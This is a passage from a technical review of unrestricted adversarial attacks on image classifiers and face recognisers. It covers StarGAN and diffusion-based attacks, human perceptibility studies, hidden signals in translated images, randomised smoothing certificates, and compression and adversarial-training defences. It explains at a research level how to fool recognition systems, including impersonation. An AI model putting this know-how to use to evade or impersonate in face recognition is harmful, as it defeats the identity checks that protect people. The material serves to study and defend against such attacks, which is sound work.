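The GAN loses its speed advantage over the diffusion model when both have to search for each picture. Chen and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with Song and colleagues' GAN by using both to generate new faces that attack the same adversarially trained gender classifier. AdvDiffuser succeeded 99.1% of the time and took 12.8 seconds per image, compared with 91.1% and 23.6 seconds for the GAN.

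*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trains a new diffusion model on adversarial images. The model then generates more of them by ordinary denoising, without gradients from the classifier. A developer could train such a model by accident if an attacker slipped adversarial images into the training data. The finished model produces adversarial images in about the same proportion as they appeared in that data.

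## Do people still see the original content, and is the visible edit what fools the model?

A translated face is an unrestricted adversarial example only if people still recognise the person in it. Anyone who says that a visible edit, such as blond hair, fooled the recogniser also assumes that the edit caused the mistake. Researchers have tested both assumptions far less thoroughly than they have measured attack success rates.

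### What researchers asked people

Most of the human studies paid online workers to look at pictures and reported a percentage, but the percentages answer different questions.

| Study | What people saw | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, labels | One generated digit | Which digit is it, if any? | 87% to 89% got the intended label |
| Song and colleagues, realism | A generated digit and a genuine one | Which is synthetic? | 77% to 78% correct |
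| Kakizaki and Yoshida | A face and its translation | Same person? | 76.6% yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | A face and its attacked version | Which looks more reasonable? | 39.1% chose the attacked face |
| Bhattad and colleagues | A photograph and its recoloured version | Which is realistic? | 43% to 48% chose the recoloured one |

Only the questions about the digit and the person concern the true label. The other three measure realism, and an image can keep its label without looking real. Song and colleagues showed this with a single attack, which generated digits that fooled two certified classifiers. The majority vote of five workers matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. Yet workers who saw a generated digit next to a genuine one usually spotted the fake.

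Some failures don't show in the averages. When the intended digit was a 1, the majority agreed only 48.3% of the time for one classifier and 57.3% for the other.

An image can also look real but no longer fit its original label. If an attacker in Qiu and colleagues' study had submitted a genuine photograph of the target person, people would have found it as reasonable as the original, so it would have scored about 50%, better than the actual attack. The verifier would also have accepted it, correctly. Qiu and colleagues chose 17 attributes that they thought could be changed without changing a person's identity, but they didn't ask anyone whether the finished faces still showed the same person.

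### What 76.6% leaves open

Kakizaki and Yoshida showed each of 100 pairs of original and translated faces to five workers. In 383 of the 500 answers (76.6%), the worker said the two pictures showed the same person.

That average could come from very different results for individual faces. A majority of the five workers could have said "same person" for all 100 pairs, if the doubts were spread evenly, or for as few as 61, if all five said so for those pairs and only two did for each of the rest. The number of pairs that all five workers judged to show the same person could be anything from 0 to 76. The paper doesn't break down the results by pair, or by whether the edit changed hair, makeup or glasses.

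The study also had no comparison group. Workers might have said yes to only 85% of pairs of ordinary photographs of the same person, in which case the translated faces did fairly well. They might also have said yes to many pairs of different people if the pose, clothes and background matched, as they do in a translated image and its original, because these strongly suggest that two pictures belong together. The most useful comparison would be with StarGAN's ordinary translations. If those had scored 98%, the attack would have reduced recognisability by about 21 points, and if they had scored 78%, by almost nothing.

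Kakizaki and Yoshida also reported the attack's success rate separately from the workers' answers. If 90% of the faces fooled the recogniser and workers still saw the same person in 77%, then between 67% and 77% of the faces met both conditions. The true figure may be near the lower end, because the faces that changed most were probably the most likely to fool the recogniser and the least likely to look like the same person.

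### How real the pictures look

Qiu and colleagues showed each pair for two seconds, then gave people unlimited time to answer. They collected 2,620 answers from 77 people. People chose SemanticAdv's faces 39.1% of the time and, under the same conditions, chose faces from Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack 30.3% of the time. Both figures are well below 50%, so people often noticed something wrong.

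Qiu and colleagues had pushed these faces furthest past the verifier's threshold so that the attack would transfer. With a looser setting, people chose the attacked face 45.4% of the time, but the success rate on the commercial service Face++ dropped from 67.7% to 20.0%. The most natural-looking faces and the ones that transferred best therefore came from different versions of the attack.

Bhattad and colleagues used a similar design with ImageNet photographs. At least ten workers judged each pair, which appeared for three seconds, and 598 workers took part. On a scale where 0.5 means people can't tell real from edited, the recoloured pictures scored between 0.427 and 0.476, and the texture attack between 0.406 and 0.433. Two standard pixel attacks scored 0.497 and 0.506, so they looked more real than the unrestricted attacks, the reverse of Qiu and colleagues' result. This is probably because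 a little noise is enough to change an ImageNet label, whereas Qiu and colleagues' pixel attack had to make one face match another very closely, which left visible noise.

Careless answers make an attack look better in such tests. If attentive viewers chose the altered picture 20% of the time but half of all answers were random guesses, the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.35. Bhattad and colleagues limited this by excluding anyone who finished the study in under 30 seconds.

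Fazlija and colleagues took more precautions. They required their 346 participants to pass a colour-vision test and a comprehension check, and excluded anyone who failed two of six attention checks. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). A separate group rated each attack. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

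| Attack | Fooled the model | Rating of real photographs | Rating of altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP, another diffusion attack | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two average ratings differed by at most 0.2. No attack met this threshold. AdvPP came closest, with a difference of 1.1, and it also fooled the model least often.

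The recoloured pictures that nearly passed in Bhattad and colleagues' study therefore failed badly in this one. People had longer to look, averaging about six seconds per image, and the attention checks removed some of the guessing. The target model also mattered, because an attack may need larger and more obvious changes to fool a model trained to withstand small perturbations.

An image can get a low rating and still keep its label. Natural Color Fool gave a green lizard a lurid red tint that made it look obviously edited, but it was still a lizard. It's less clear whether ACA's outputs keep their labels. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Their participants rated how modified the images looked but didn't name the objects, so we can't tell from the ratings how many of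 these images kept their label.

DiffAttack did better in a small study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026). Eight people viewed images one at a time and labelled each "original" or "modified". They labelled 57.0% of DiffAttack's images original, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs and 11.5% to 19.2% of images from the other three attacks. With only eight participants, this is at most a hint that DiffAttack's edits are harder to spot than pixel noise strong enough to transfer to other models.

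### Replacing the human judges with models

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using other models as judges. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and at least 87% of the images from four of the attacks as modified. But it flagged only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's as modified, and these were the two attacks that made people least sure about the real photographs. Such a model can cheaply reject an obviously bad attack, but it can't show that an attack is imperceptible.

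Statistical measures of image quality did worse. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one score, Natural Color Fool ranked first, although people had rated its images lowest.

Researchers can also use models to check whether the original content is still there. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) adapted NatADiff, the diffusion attack with a second prompt naming both classes, to pictures that had to keep a particular subject, such as a certain candle. Stronger guidance raised its success rate against ResNet-50 from 31.8% to 98.8%. SAM3, a separate segmentation model, then found the subject in both the attacked and unattacked pictures in only 306 of 600 pairs. Some pictures had lost the candle even with the adversarial guidance switched off, and mostly showed features of the target class. The classifier's answer may be reasonable for such pictures, but they count as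 successes in the 98.8%.

This is a stricter test than a realism score, but the segmentation model's mistakes affect the result. For example, SAM3 might miss a candle that a person would see immediately.

### What translation does without an attack

The other assumption is that the visible edit causes the mistake. As a control, Kakizaki and Yoshida trained StarGAN without the fourth loss, so that it learned to change hair, makeup or glasses but not to fool the recognition models. They then tested those models on the edited images. The table shows how often the models identified the right person.

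| Recognition model | Original photographs | Ordinary translations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 10 people | 97% | 85% |
| ResNet50, 10 people | 100% | 93% |
| VGG16, 100 people | 95% | 73% |
| ResNet50, 100 people | 96% | 75% |

They concluded that the models are "robust against simply changing domain labels". That is fair for the ten-person ResNet50 but not for the 100-person models, which misidentified about a quarter of translated faces, five or six times as many as before translation. Someone who only wanted to avoid recognition could therefore succeed about a quarter of the time with an ordinary photo editor.

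For impersonation, by contrast, almost all of the full attack's success must come from the fourth loss. The 100-person VGG16 misidentified 27% of the faces. If those errors were spread evenly over the 99 wrong names, each name would get fewer than 0.3% of the faces. Real errors cluster on some names, but hardly enough to explain why the full attack produced the chosen name 96% to 98% of the time.

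We can't tell from the control how the fourth loss achieves this. It might change the visible edit, for example by choosing a shade of blond and a style of makeup that suit the target. Or it might leave the visible edit unchanged and add a faint pattern that only the recognition model responds to.

The control also doesn't isolate the effect of the edit, because some of the lost accuracy could come from StarGAN reproducing faces imperfectly. Kakizaki and Yoshida could have measured that loss by translating each face to the label it already had. They didn't show the ordinary translations to people either, so we don't know how many of the misidentified faces had become hard for anyone to recognise.

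Qiu and colleagues' controls for SemanticAdv gave much clearer results. The research verifiers almost never matched ordinary edits, or faces that StarGAN had merely reproduced, to the target. Face++ matched 2.0% of the original photographs and 4.2% of the ordinary edits, compared with 67.7% for the full attack.

### Signals hidden in translated images

Translation networks can hide information even when they aren't trained for an attack. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map, but the network restored every dot when it turned the map back into a photograph.

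The information had to be somewhere in the map. When Chu and colleagues greatly increased the contrast, fine patterns appeared in areas that had looked empty. To see how the network stored them, they added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the restored photograph changed. If $G$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map and $F$ turns the map back, the measure is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\|F(G(x)+z) - F(G(x))\|_1\big].$$

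Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 brought $V$ almost to its maximum. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. The network had therefore stored most of the information in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible streets and buildings.

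CycleGAN hides details of the photograph in the map because its cycle-consistency loss requires the exact photograph to be reconstructed from the map. An ordinary map doesn't contain enough information for this, since many photographs that differ in roof colours or the positions of trees correspond to the same map. The discriminator doesn't penalize the hidden details as long as the map looks normal.

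Chu and colleagues then showed that this is close to an adversarial attack. Given an aerial photograph and an unrelated map, they used gradient descent to find a small change to the map that made $F$ produce that photograph. The altered map looked the same as the original. The change needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that $F$ was learning to be sensitive to hidden signals while $G$ was learning to produce them.

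StarGAN's training also rewards hiding information in the image. Many shades of dark hair can become the same blond, but the reconstruction loss requires the generator to recover the original shade pixel by pixel. A signal hidden for that purpose needn't affect a face recogniser. The fourth loss, however, directly rewards any pattern that makes the recogniser identify the face as the target, and none of the other losses penalises a pattern for being invisible. It would be surprising if Kakizaki and Yoshida's generators didn't use invisible patterns this way, but their paper reports no test for them.

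Shapira and colleagues found direct evidence that DiffPrivate, a later diffusion-based face editor they compared with BoundStyle, owes part of its success to imperceptible perturbations. JPEG compression and training the recogniser against small pixel perturbations both made DiffPrivate much less effective. Neither should have much effect on a visible change in someone's features. The researchers also subtracted each original photograph from its edited version and measured how much of the difference lay in fine detail. This is weaker evidence, because an editor that redraws skin or hair changes fine detail whether or not that detail fools the recogniser.

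### Telling the edit from a hidden signal

If the visible edit causes the mistake, the attack should still work after slight blurring or compression, which damages faint patterns but leaves the edit visible. Researchers have mostly run this test to see whether compression works as a defence, but the results are also evidence about what causes the mistake.

When Bhattad and colleagues saved adversarial images as JPEGs at quality 75, the success rate of their recolouring attack fell from 99.8% to 42.6%, and that of Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack fell from 99.9% to 11.5%. The recolouring depends less on fine detail, but more than half of its images no longer fooled the model, even though their colours would have looked almost the same. This doesn't prove that those images contained hidden noise, because JPEG usually stores colour less precisely than brightness and so may disturb a colour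 attack in particular.

SemanticAdv also survived JPEG compression, blurring and a reduction in colour levels better than the pixel attack did. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), neither blurring nor compression helped much. The chance that a model ranked a positive case above a negative one was 0.444 under attack, 0.458 after blurring and 0.465 after compression, while guessing would give 0.5. Faint noise therefore seems unlikely to explain most of this attack's effect. Clinicians also assessed the altered X-rays, and the paper describes the changes as clinically stable.

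Even if an attack survives blurring, the edit a person would name may not be what fools the classifier. The attack could work by slightly widening the nose or shifting the shadows around the eyes, while viewers notice only the hair. Bhattad and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their recoloured photographs, which contained patches where the colour changed but the brightness didn't. Colour changes in natural photographs mostly occur along edges, so the classifier had probably never seen such patches in training and may have reacted to them. The patches are visible and smooth enough to survive some compression, but they are nothing like the edit a viewer would describe.

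An attack can also fail after a blur simply because it only narrowly fooled the model. Kakizaki and Yoshida's training stopped pushing the target's logit higher once it was 0.3 ahead, so almost any disturbance might undo the misclassification. A fair test would apply the same blur to original photographs and ordinary translations, and include faces that fool the model by a wide margin.

Swapping the edit gives a more direct answer. Let $x$ be a photograph of a dark-haired person, $x_{blond}$ an ordinary blond translation and $x_{adv}$ an adversarial blond translation by the same network. One can transfer only what the attack added:

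$$x_{swap} = x + (x_{adv} - x_{blond}).$$

If the recogniser still identifies this dark-haired face as the target, the blond hair was unnecessary for the attack. As a control, Qiu and colleagues ran the reverse swap, replacing $x_{adv}$ with $x_{blond}$, and the attack almost always failed. Neither they nor Kakizaki and Yoshida reported the test with the dark-haired face.

Another approach is to give the attack too few controls to build a hidden pattern. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack can only shift the hue and saturation of the whole picture, so the visible colours must have been responsible when it fooled Fazlija and colleagues' model 14% of the time. Joshi and colleagues' attack on a gender classifier often succeeded with one to three sliders, which also suggests that the visible edit was responsible, although extreme slider settings may produce artefacts. When Qiu and colleagues limited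 SemanticAdv to adjusting a single number, it failed almost completely.

The best evidence that visible edits fool the model therefore comes from easy tasks, where any wrong label counts as a success or there are only two labels. For impersonation, ordinary edits have almost no effect, and success depends on whatever else the attack adds. If a person dyed their hair to match one of Kakizaki and Yoshida's adversarial faces, the model would probably not identify them as the target.

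## What do norm-based defences still guarantee against these images?

A certificate for a model $g$ and a photograph $x$ is a statement of the form

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| < R,$$

where $R$ is the certified radius. To prove it false, someone has to find an image closer than $R$ to the photograph that gets a different label. If a recogniser gives the wrong name to a blond translation at a distance of $20R$, the certificate is still true, but it doesn't cover that image. Song and colleagues and Kakizaki and Yoshida both made images that certificates don't cover. Both papers say that this doesn't break the certified defences, because the threat model is different.

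A certificate doesn't depend on the true label. Anyone can compute one around any image, including an adversarial one. If a model confidently gives a translated face the wrong name, the certificate for that name can still be valid. A change within the radius can also alter an image's true label, as it did for some of the digits Tramèr and colleagues modified.

### Randomised smoothing

Most certification methods analyse a particular network's layers, and in 2019 none of those methods could handle a network large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a technique that treats the network as a black box. It turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier

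$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

$g$ makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common label. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.

Suppose $f$ labels a noisy copy of $x$ "cat" with probability $p$, which is more than one half. An attacker adds $\delta$ to $x$, which shifts all the noisy copies by $\delta$. We want to know how far they can shift before "cat" could lose its majority.

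The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with "cat" on the near side and another label on the far side. If noisy copies land on the near side with probability $p$, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability $p$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. "Cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so

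$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With noise of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. A more general formula also uses the probability of the second most common label and can give a larger radius when the remaining copies are split among several labels.

On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 labelled 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee that no change within that radius would alter the label. For a radius of 3, the best classifier did so for only 12% of images, and it labelled just 44% of unaltered images correctly. Image translation can make much larger changes. Suppose it recolours hair that fills a fifth of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, shifting each colour channel by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new image is then at an ℓ2 distance of about 69 from the original, far outside both radii.

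Cohen and colleagues also proved that the label probabilities alone can't support a larger guarantee. For any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier has the same probabilities around $x$ but changes its answer. This limit applies to harmless changes as well as attacks. For example, if turning dark hair blond changes a photograph by more than $R$, counting the labels of noisy copies of the original can't certify that the classifier's answer will stay the same.

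### What a thousand noisy copies can certify

In practice, $p$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses a small set of noisy copies to guess the most common label. It then runs $n$ new copies through $f$ and calculates a lower bound on $p$, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ that the certificate is wrong. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. The radius therefore has a ceiling:

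$$R_{max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

Kakizaki and Yoshida trained the ten-person versions of their two recognition models on noisy faces, then applied this procedure to them. They used 1,000 copies, a failure probability of 0.001, and noise with standard deviations of 125 and 255 on the 0-to-255 scale. The lower bound on $p$ can't exceed $0.001^{1/1000}$, or about 0.9931, which corresponds to 2.463 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. Multiplying 2.463 by each noise level gives a largest possible radius of about 308 for the weaker noise and 628 for the stronger noise.

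The reported radii were all below 630. The number of copies and the noise level alone would explain that limit, however robust the recogniser was. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 copies, which would have raised the maximum possible radius to about 972.

Even a radius of 628 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values by the same amount can change each by only about 1.6 levels within that radius. The common L-infinity budget of 8 levels allows an L2 distance of about 3,100, so these certificates don't fully cover ordinary norm-bounded attacks either.

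### Checking the distances

Kakizaki and Yoshida compared the radii with the average size of the changes their generators made, which they describe as L2 distances. The largest possible L2 distance between two images of this size is between one that is completely black and one that is completely white:

$$255\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 98{,}935.$$

Two of the three averages they report for the VGG16 model are far larger than that.

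| Edit | Reported average | As an L2 distance | As a squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 14,739 | Possible | Distance of 121 |
| Makeup | 461,290,430 | Impossible | Distance of 21,478 |
| Glasses | 3,589,136 | Impossible | Distance of 1,895 |

The figures can't all be L2 distances. If they are squared distances, the average change for hair colour is about 121, well below the ceiling of 628, and the comparison no longer shows that these images lie outside the certified region. The paper doesn't mention squaring, so that reading is only an inference from the arithmetic.

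Squaring doesn't explain the figures well either. If 14,739 were a squared distance, the distance itself would be about 121, a typical change of about 0.3 levels per value, which nobody would see as blond hair. Recolouring hair by 0.4, as in the example, gives about 17,700 on this scale, so 14,739 looks like an ordinary L2 distance. The makeup average for the ResNet50 model, 461,290,700, also differs from the VGG16 average by less than one part in a million, even though separate generators made the images. This near match suggests a mistake in the calculation for makeup and perhaps for glasses.

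Kakizaki and Yoshida's conclusion about distance is probably still right. Changing only 1% of the values by 26 levels gives an L2 distance of about 1,000. A clearly visible change of hair colour should produce a far larger distance, as should most makeup and glasses.

But an image outside the radius doesn't necessarily fool the smoothed model. Kakizaki and Yoshida compared distances and did not report how the smoothed models labelled the translated faces. The faces might not fool those models, because the generators were trained against the ordinary models and strong random noise could drown out any faint signals in the faces. Kakizaki and Yoshida list as a contribution that the images "bypass a state-of-the-art certified defense", but their experiment shows only that the certificates don't apply.

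A certificate centred on an ordinary translation, instead of the original photograph, might still limit the attack. Suppose the smoothed model correctly identifies the person in such a translation, one that makes the hair blond, with a radius of 600. The model would then give the same name to any adversarial version less than 600 away from that translation. To change the name, an attacker would have to alter the visible edit further or add a stronger hidden signal. Kakizaki and Yoshida measured distances from the original photographs, so we don't know how many of their adversarial images such certificates would have covered.

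### Generated digits against certified classifiers

Song and colleagues tested their generated digits on two MNIST classifiers certified against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. One classifier used a method by Raghunathan and colleagues, and the other used the method from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. The certificates guarantee that no attack within this budget can succeed on more than 35.0% of images for the first classifier or 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues report success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% for their generated digits.

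These percentages measure different things. The caps are shares of a fixed set of MNIST digits. Song and colleagues collected 1,000 generated images per digit that already fooled the classifier, and the success rate is the share of those images that people gave the intended label. An 88.8% success rate therefore means that the search could produce clear digits that the classifier gets wrong, and that most of the images it found were clear, not that the classifier fails on 88.8% of clear digits.

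PGD, an ordinary pixel attack, can also fool these models if its budget exceeds the certificate, but people detected its altered digits more often than the generated ones. With a budget of 0.31, PGD succeeded 86.0% of the time, and people picked out the altered digit in 92.9% of comparisons with a genuine one. With a budget of 0.2, those rates were 83.5% and 87.6%. The corresponding detection rates for the generated digits were 76.8% and 78.2%.

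Song and colleagues also tested whether their adversarial images transfer to other models. They made digits that fooled the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, kept those that people labelled as intended, and tested other classifiers on them. The table gives each classifier's accuracy. In the last column, the attack also added pixel noise of up to 0.3.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with noise |
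|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, *Provable defenses* | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without the added noise, both certified models made more mistakes than the undefended ones, which may be partly because they were trained for the certificate. Cohen and colleagues point out that the *Provable defenses* method tends to constrain a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero. A network with less capacity may be worse at recognising unusual digits.

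### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training offers no formal guarantee to break, but we can ask whether any of the robustness it gives carries over to larger changes.

Song and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks directly. PGD succeeded on 10.4% of images for MNIST, 59.9% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 20.5% for the CelebA gender classifier. The generated images succeeded 85.2%, 84.2% and 91.1% of the time, respectively. They caution against comparing these rates directly, because PGD was limited to small perturbations and could aim for any wrong label, while their attack had to produce a chosen one.

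Qiu and colleagues tested SemanticAdv, their attack that blends StarGAN's feature maps, on a network trained to recognise ten people from CelebA. The network was adversarially trained using PGD with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. Its accuracy was 86.7% on ordinary photographs, 46.7% under PGD and 10% under SemanticAdv. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 93.3% on ordinary photographs and 0% under SemanticAdv.

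The test set was probably very small. Qiu and colleagues set aside a tenth of ten people's photographs for testing, and all of these percentages fit a set of 30 images. If so, the defended network correctly identified 14 faces under PGD and three under SemanticAdv. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the true accuracy under SemanticAdv could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

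Bhattad and colleagues got a result that seems more encouraging. They used their recolouring and texture attacks to make images that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, and at most 19.4% of those images also fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152. They also tested an ordinary ResNet-152, and the comparison with that model matters more than the 19.4% figure.

| Images made against ResNet-50 | Fooled ordinary ResNet-152 | Fooled adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
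|---|---|---|
| Two standard pixel attacks | 1% | 1% |
| Recolouring, four settings | 7% to 17% | 10% to 19% |
| Texture, four settings | 11% to 22% | 2% to 7% |

The two studies measure different kinds of robustness. Qiu and colleagues apparently let the attack use the defended network's own gradients, so it could exploit that network's particular weaknesses. Bhattad and colleagues tested their images on a network that the attack had never used. Many of them would have failed even without a defence, as the middle column shows. The 19.4% is a transfer rate, and an attacker with the defended network's weights could do better. The same recolouring attack did so when Fazlija and colleagues aimed it directly at an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

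The table suggests that adversarial training helps against some large changes. It reduced the success of the texture attack by about 70% to 80% in every setting, but gave no consistent protection against recolouring. Bhattad and colleagues describe their texture changes as fine-grained and their colour changes as smooth. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) notes that adversarial training typically makes networks less sensitive to fine detail and more reliant on broad patterns. That would help against a borrowed texture, but not against a whole umbrella changing colour.

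### Compression and feature squeezing

Some defences clean up the image before classification, for example with JPEG compression. Feature squeezing does this by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing nearby pixels. With 16 levels per channel instead of 256, neighbouring levels are 17 apart on the original scale, so rounding erases many small changes. A change from brown hair to blond spans many levels, so rounding doesn't remove it.

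Bhattad and colleagues applied these defences to images made against an undefended ResNet-50. The table shows how often the images still fooled it.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | 16 levels | 32 levels | 2×2 smoothing | 3×3 smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack | 100% | 12% | 12% | 31% | 22% | 15% |
| An iterative pixel attack | 100% | 13% | 29% | 87% | 34% | 22% |
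| Recolouring | 100% | 43% | 38% | 70% | 34% | 41% |
| Texture | 99% | 33% | 63% | 90% | 55% | 39% |

The unrestricted attacks usually survived filtering better than the pixel attacks, though sometimes only slightly. With 32 colour levels, the iterative pixel attack did better than the recolouring, and with 2×2 smoothing the two did equally well. The results depend on both the attack and the filter, so a defence that stops one pixel attack may do little against another.

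SemanticAdv also withstood such cleaning better than Carlini and Wagner's attack did. Qiu and colleagues found that the face verifiers were still vulnerable when the attack pushed the faces well past the threshold for a match.

The SemanticAdv paper also tested a detector called AMI, which looks for adversarial faces by making a recogniser rely more on human-recognisable facial attributes. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary faces, it caught 8% of SemanticAdv's faces and 12% of those from the pixel attack. Flagging faces at random at the same rate would have caught about 10% of each.

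These results probably understate the danger from an informed attacker, because the attacks in the table did not account for the cleaning step. An attacker who knows that a system compresses its inputs can approximate the compression during the search and look for images that still fool the system afterwards.

### Attacks the defender did not expect

Testing a defence against the attack used to train it doesn't show how well it works against a new one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that measures this. The rules allow developers to train against L2 or L-infinity attacks, but not against the six used in the test. One is a pixel attack with a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Another warps the image, and a third changes the frequency components that JPEG uses to store it. The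 other three add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, with settings chosen to fool the classifier.

An attack's strength depends on its settings, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues tested each model $M$ against each attack $A$ at six sizes, then compared it with what adversarial training against that very attack can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

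Acc is the model's accuracy under attack. ATA is the best accuracy achieved at that size by training against the same attack. If a model averages 30% where models trained against the attack average 60%, its score is 50. The overall result is the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks.

They trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows some of the results, with L-infinity budgets in levels out of 255.

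| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Mean score, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against small perturbations also helped against quite different attacks. Even the worst adversarially trained model in the table scored more than twice as high as the undefended one. But raising the L-infinity budget from 4 to 32 improved the score on L-infinity attacks while lowering the score on unforeseen ones, so someone who ran only the usual L-infinity test would have chosen the wrong model. Training against L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training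 alone and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

L2 training substantially improved the scores for every attack except fog, which is probably the closest of the six to translating a clear-weather scene into bad weather. Kang and colleagues left out attacks that need a separate generative model, including those of Song and Qiu, because they considered such models fragile and hard to apply widely. Their benchmark therefore gives only indirect evidence about translated images. Its attacks also limit the strength of the warping or the weather, rather than the size of the pixel changes.

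Some models improved without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images. Training another network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

Later papers address the same problem. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) builds on Kang and colleagues' work, and MultiRobustBench (2023) tests models against multiple attacks.

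### What the standard references cover

Translated images count as evasion attacks in the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues because the attacker gives a misleading input to a model that has already been trained. Evasion includes both an invisible perturbation and a new hair colour, so a developer who reports testing for it should also state which changes the attacker could make.

*RobustBench* is much narrower. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *RobustBench* mainly tests models with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that run without manual tuning. Huang and colleagues give the usual L-infinity budgets as 8/255 for small photographs and 4/255 for ImageNet. A high rank is therefore evidence of robustness to perturbations within a small budget, but it doesn't rule out failure on edited photographs. The text-guided attack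 Instruct2Attack caused such failures in the leaderboard's strongest ImageNet model at the time.

The leaderboard also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an image. According to Huang and colleagues, stronger attacks tailored to such defences often break them, and evaluating them properly takes more work. The competitive models therefore all rely on adversarial training. Certified defences often either take much longer to classify an image or do worse than adversarially trained models against actual attacks.

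*RobustBench* lists only models designed for robustness, so *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison. It finds that recent robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unaltered images, but a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets. Ordinary mistakes count as unrestricted adversarial examples under Song and colleagues' definition, so lower accuracy gives an attacker more of them. In Kang and colleagues' tests, someone submitting ordinary photographs at random would need about eight on average before the undefended model made a mistake, but only three or four for the model trained with a budget of 32.

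## Which defences fit changes that norms do not describe?

Adversarial training searches a set of permitted changes for the one that most raises the classifier's loss. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same across a set of images. Both sets are usually balls of pixel values around a photograph, but researchers have replaced the ball with everything a generator can make from the photograph, or with everything within a certain perceptual distance of it. Others train on unrestricted examples made in advance, clean each image before classifying it, or let the classifier decline to answer.

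### Training on a translation network's worst output

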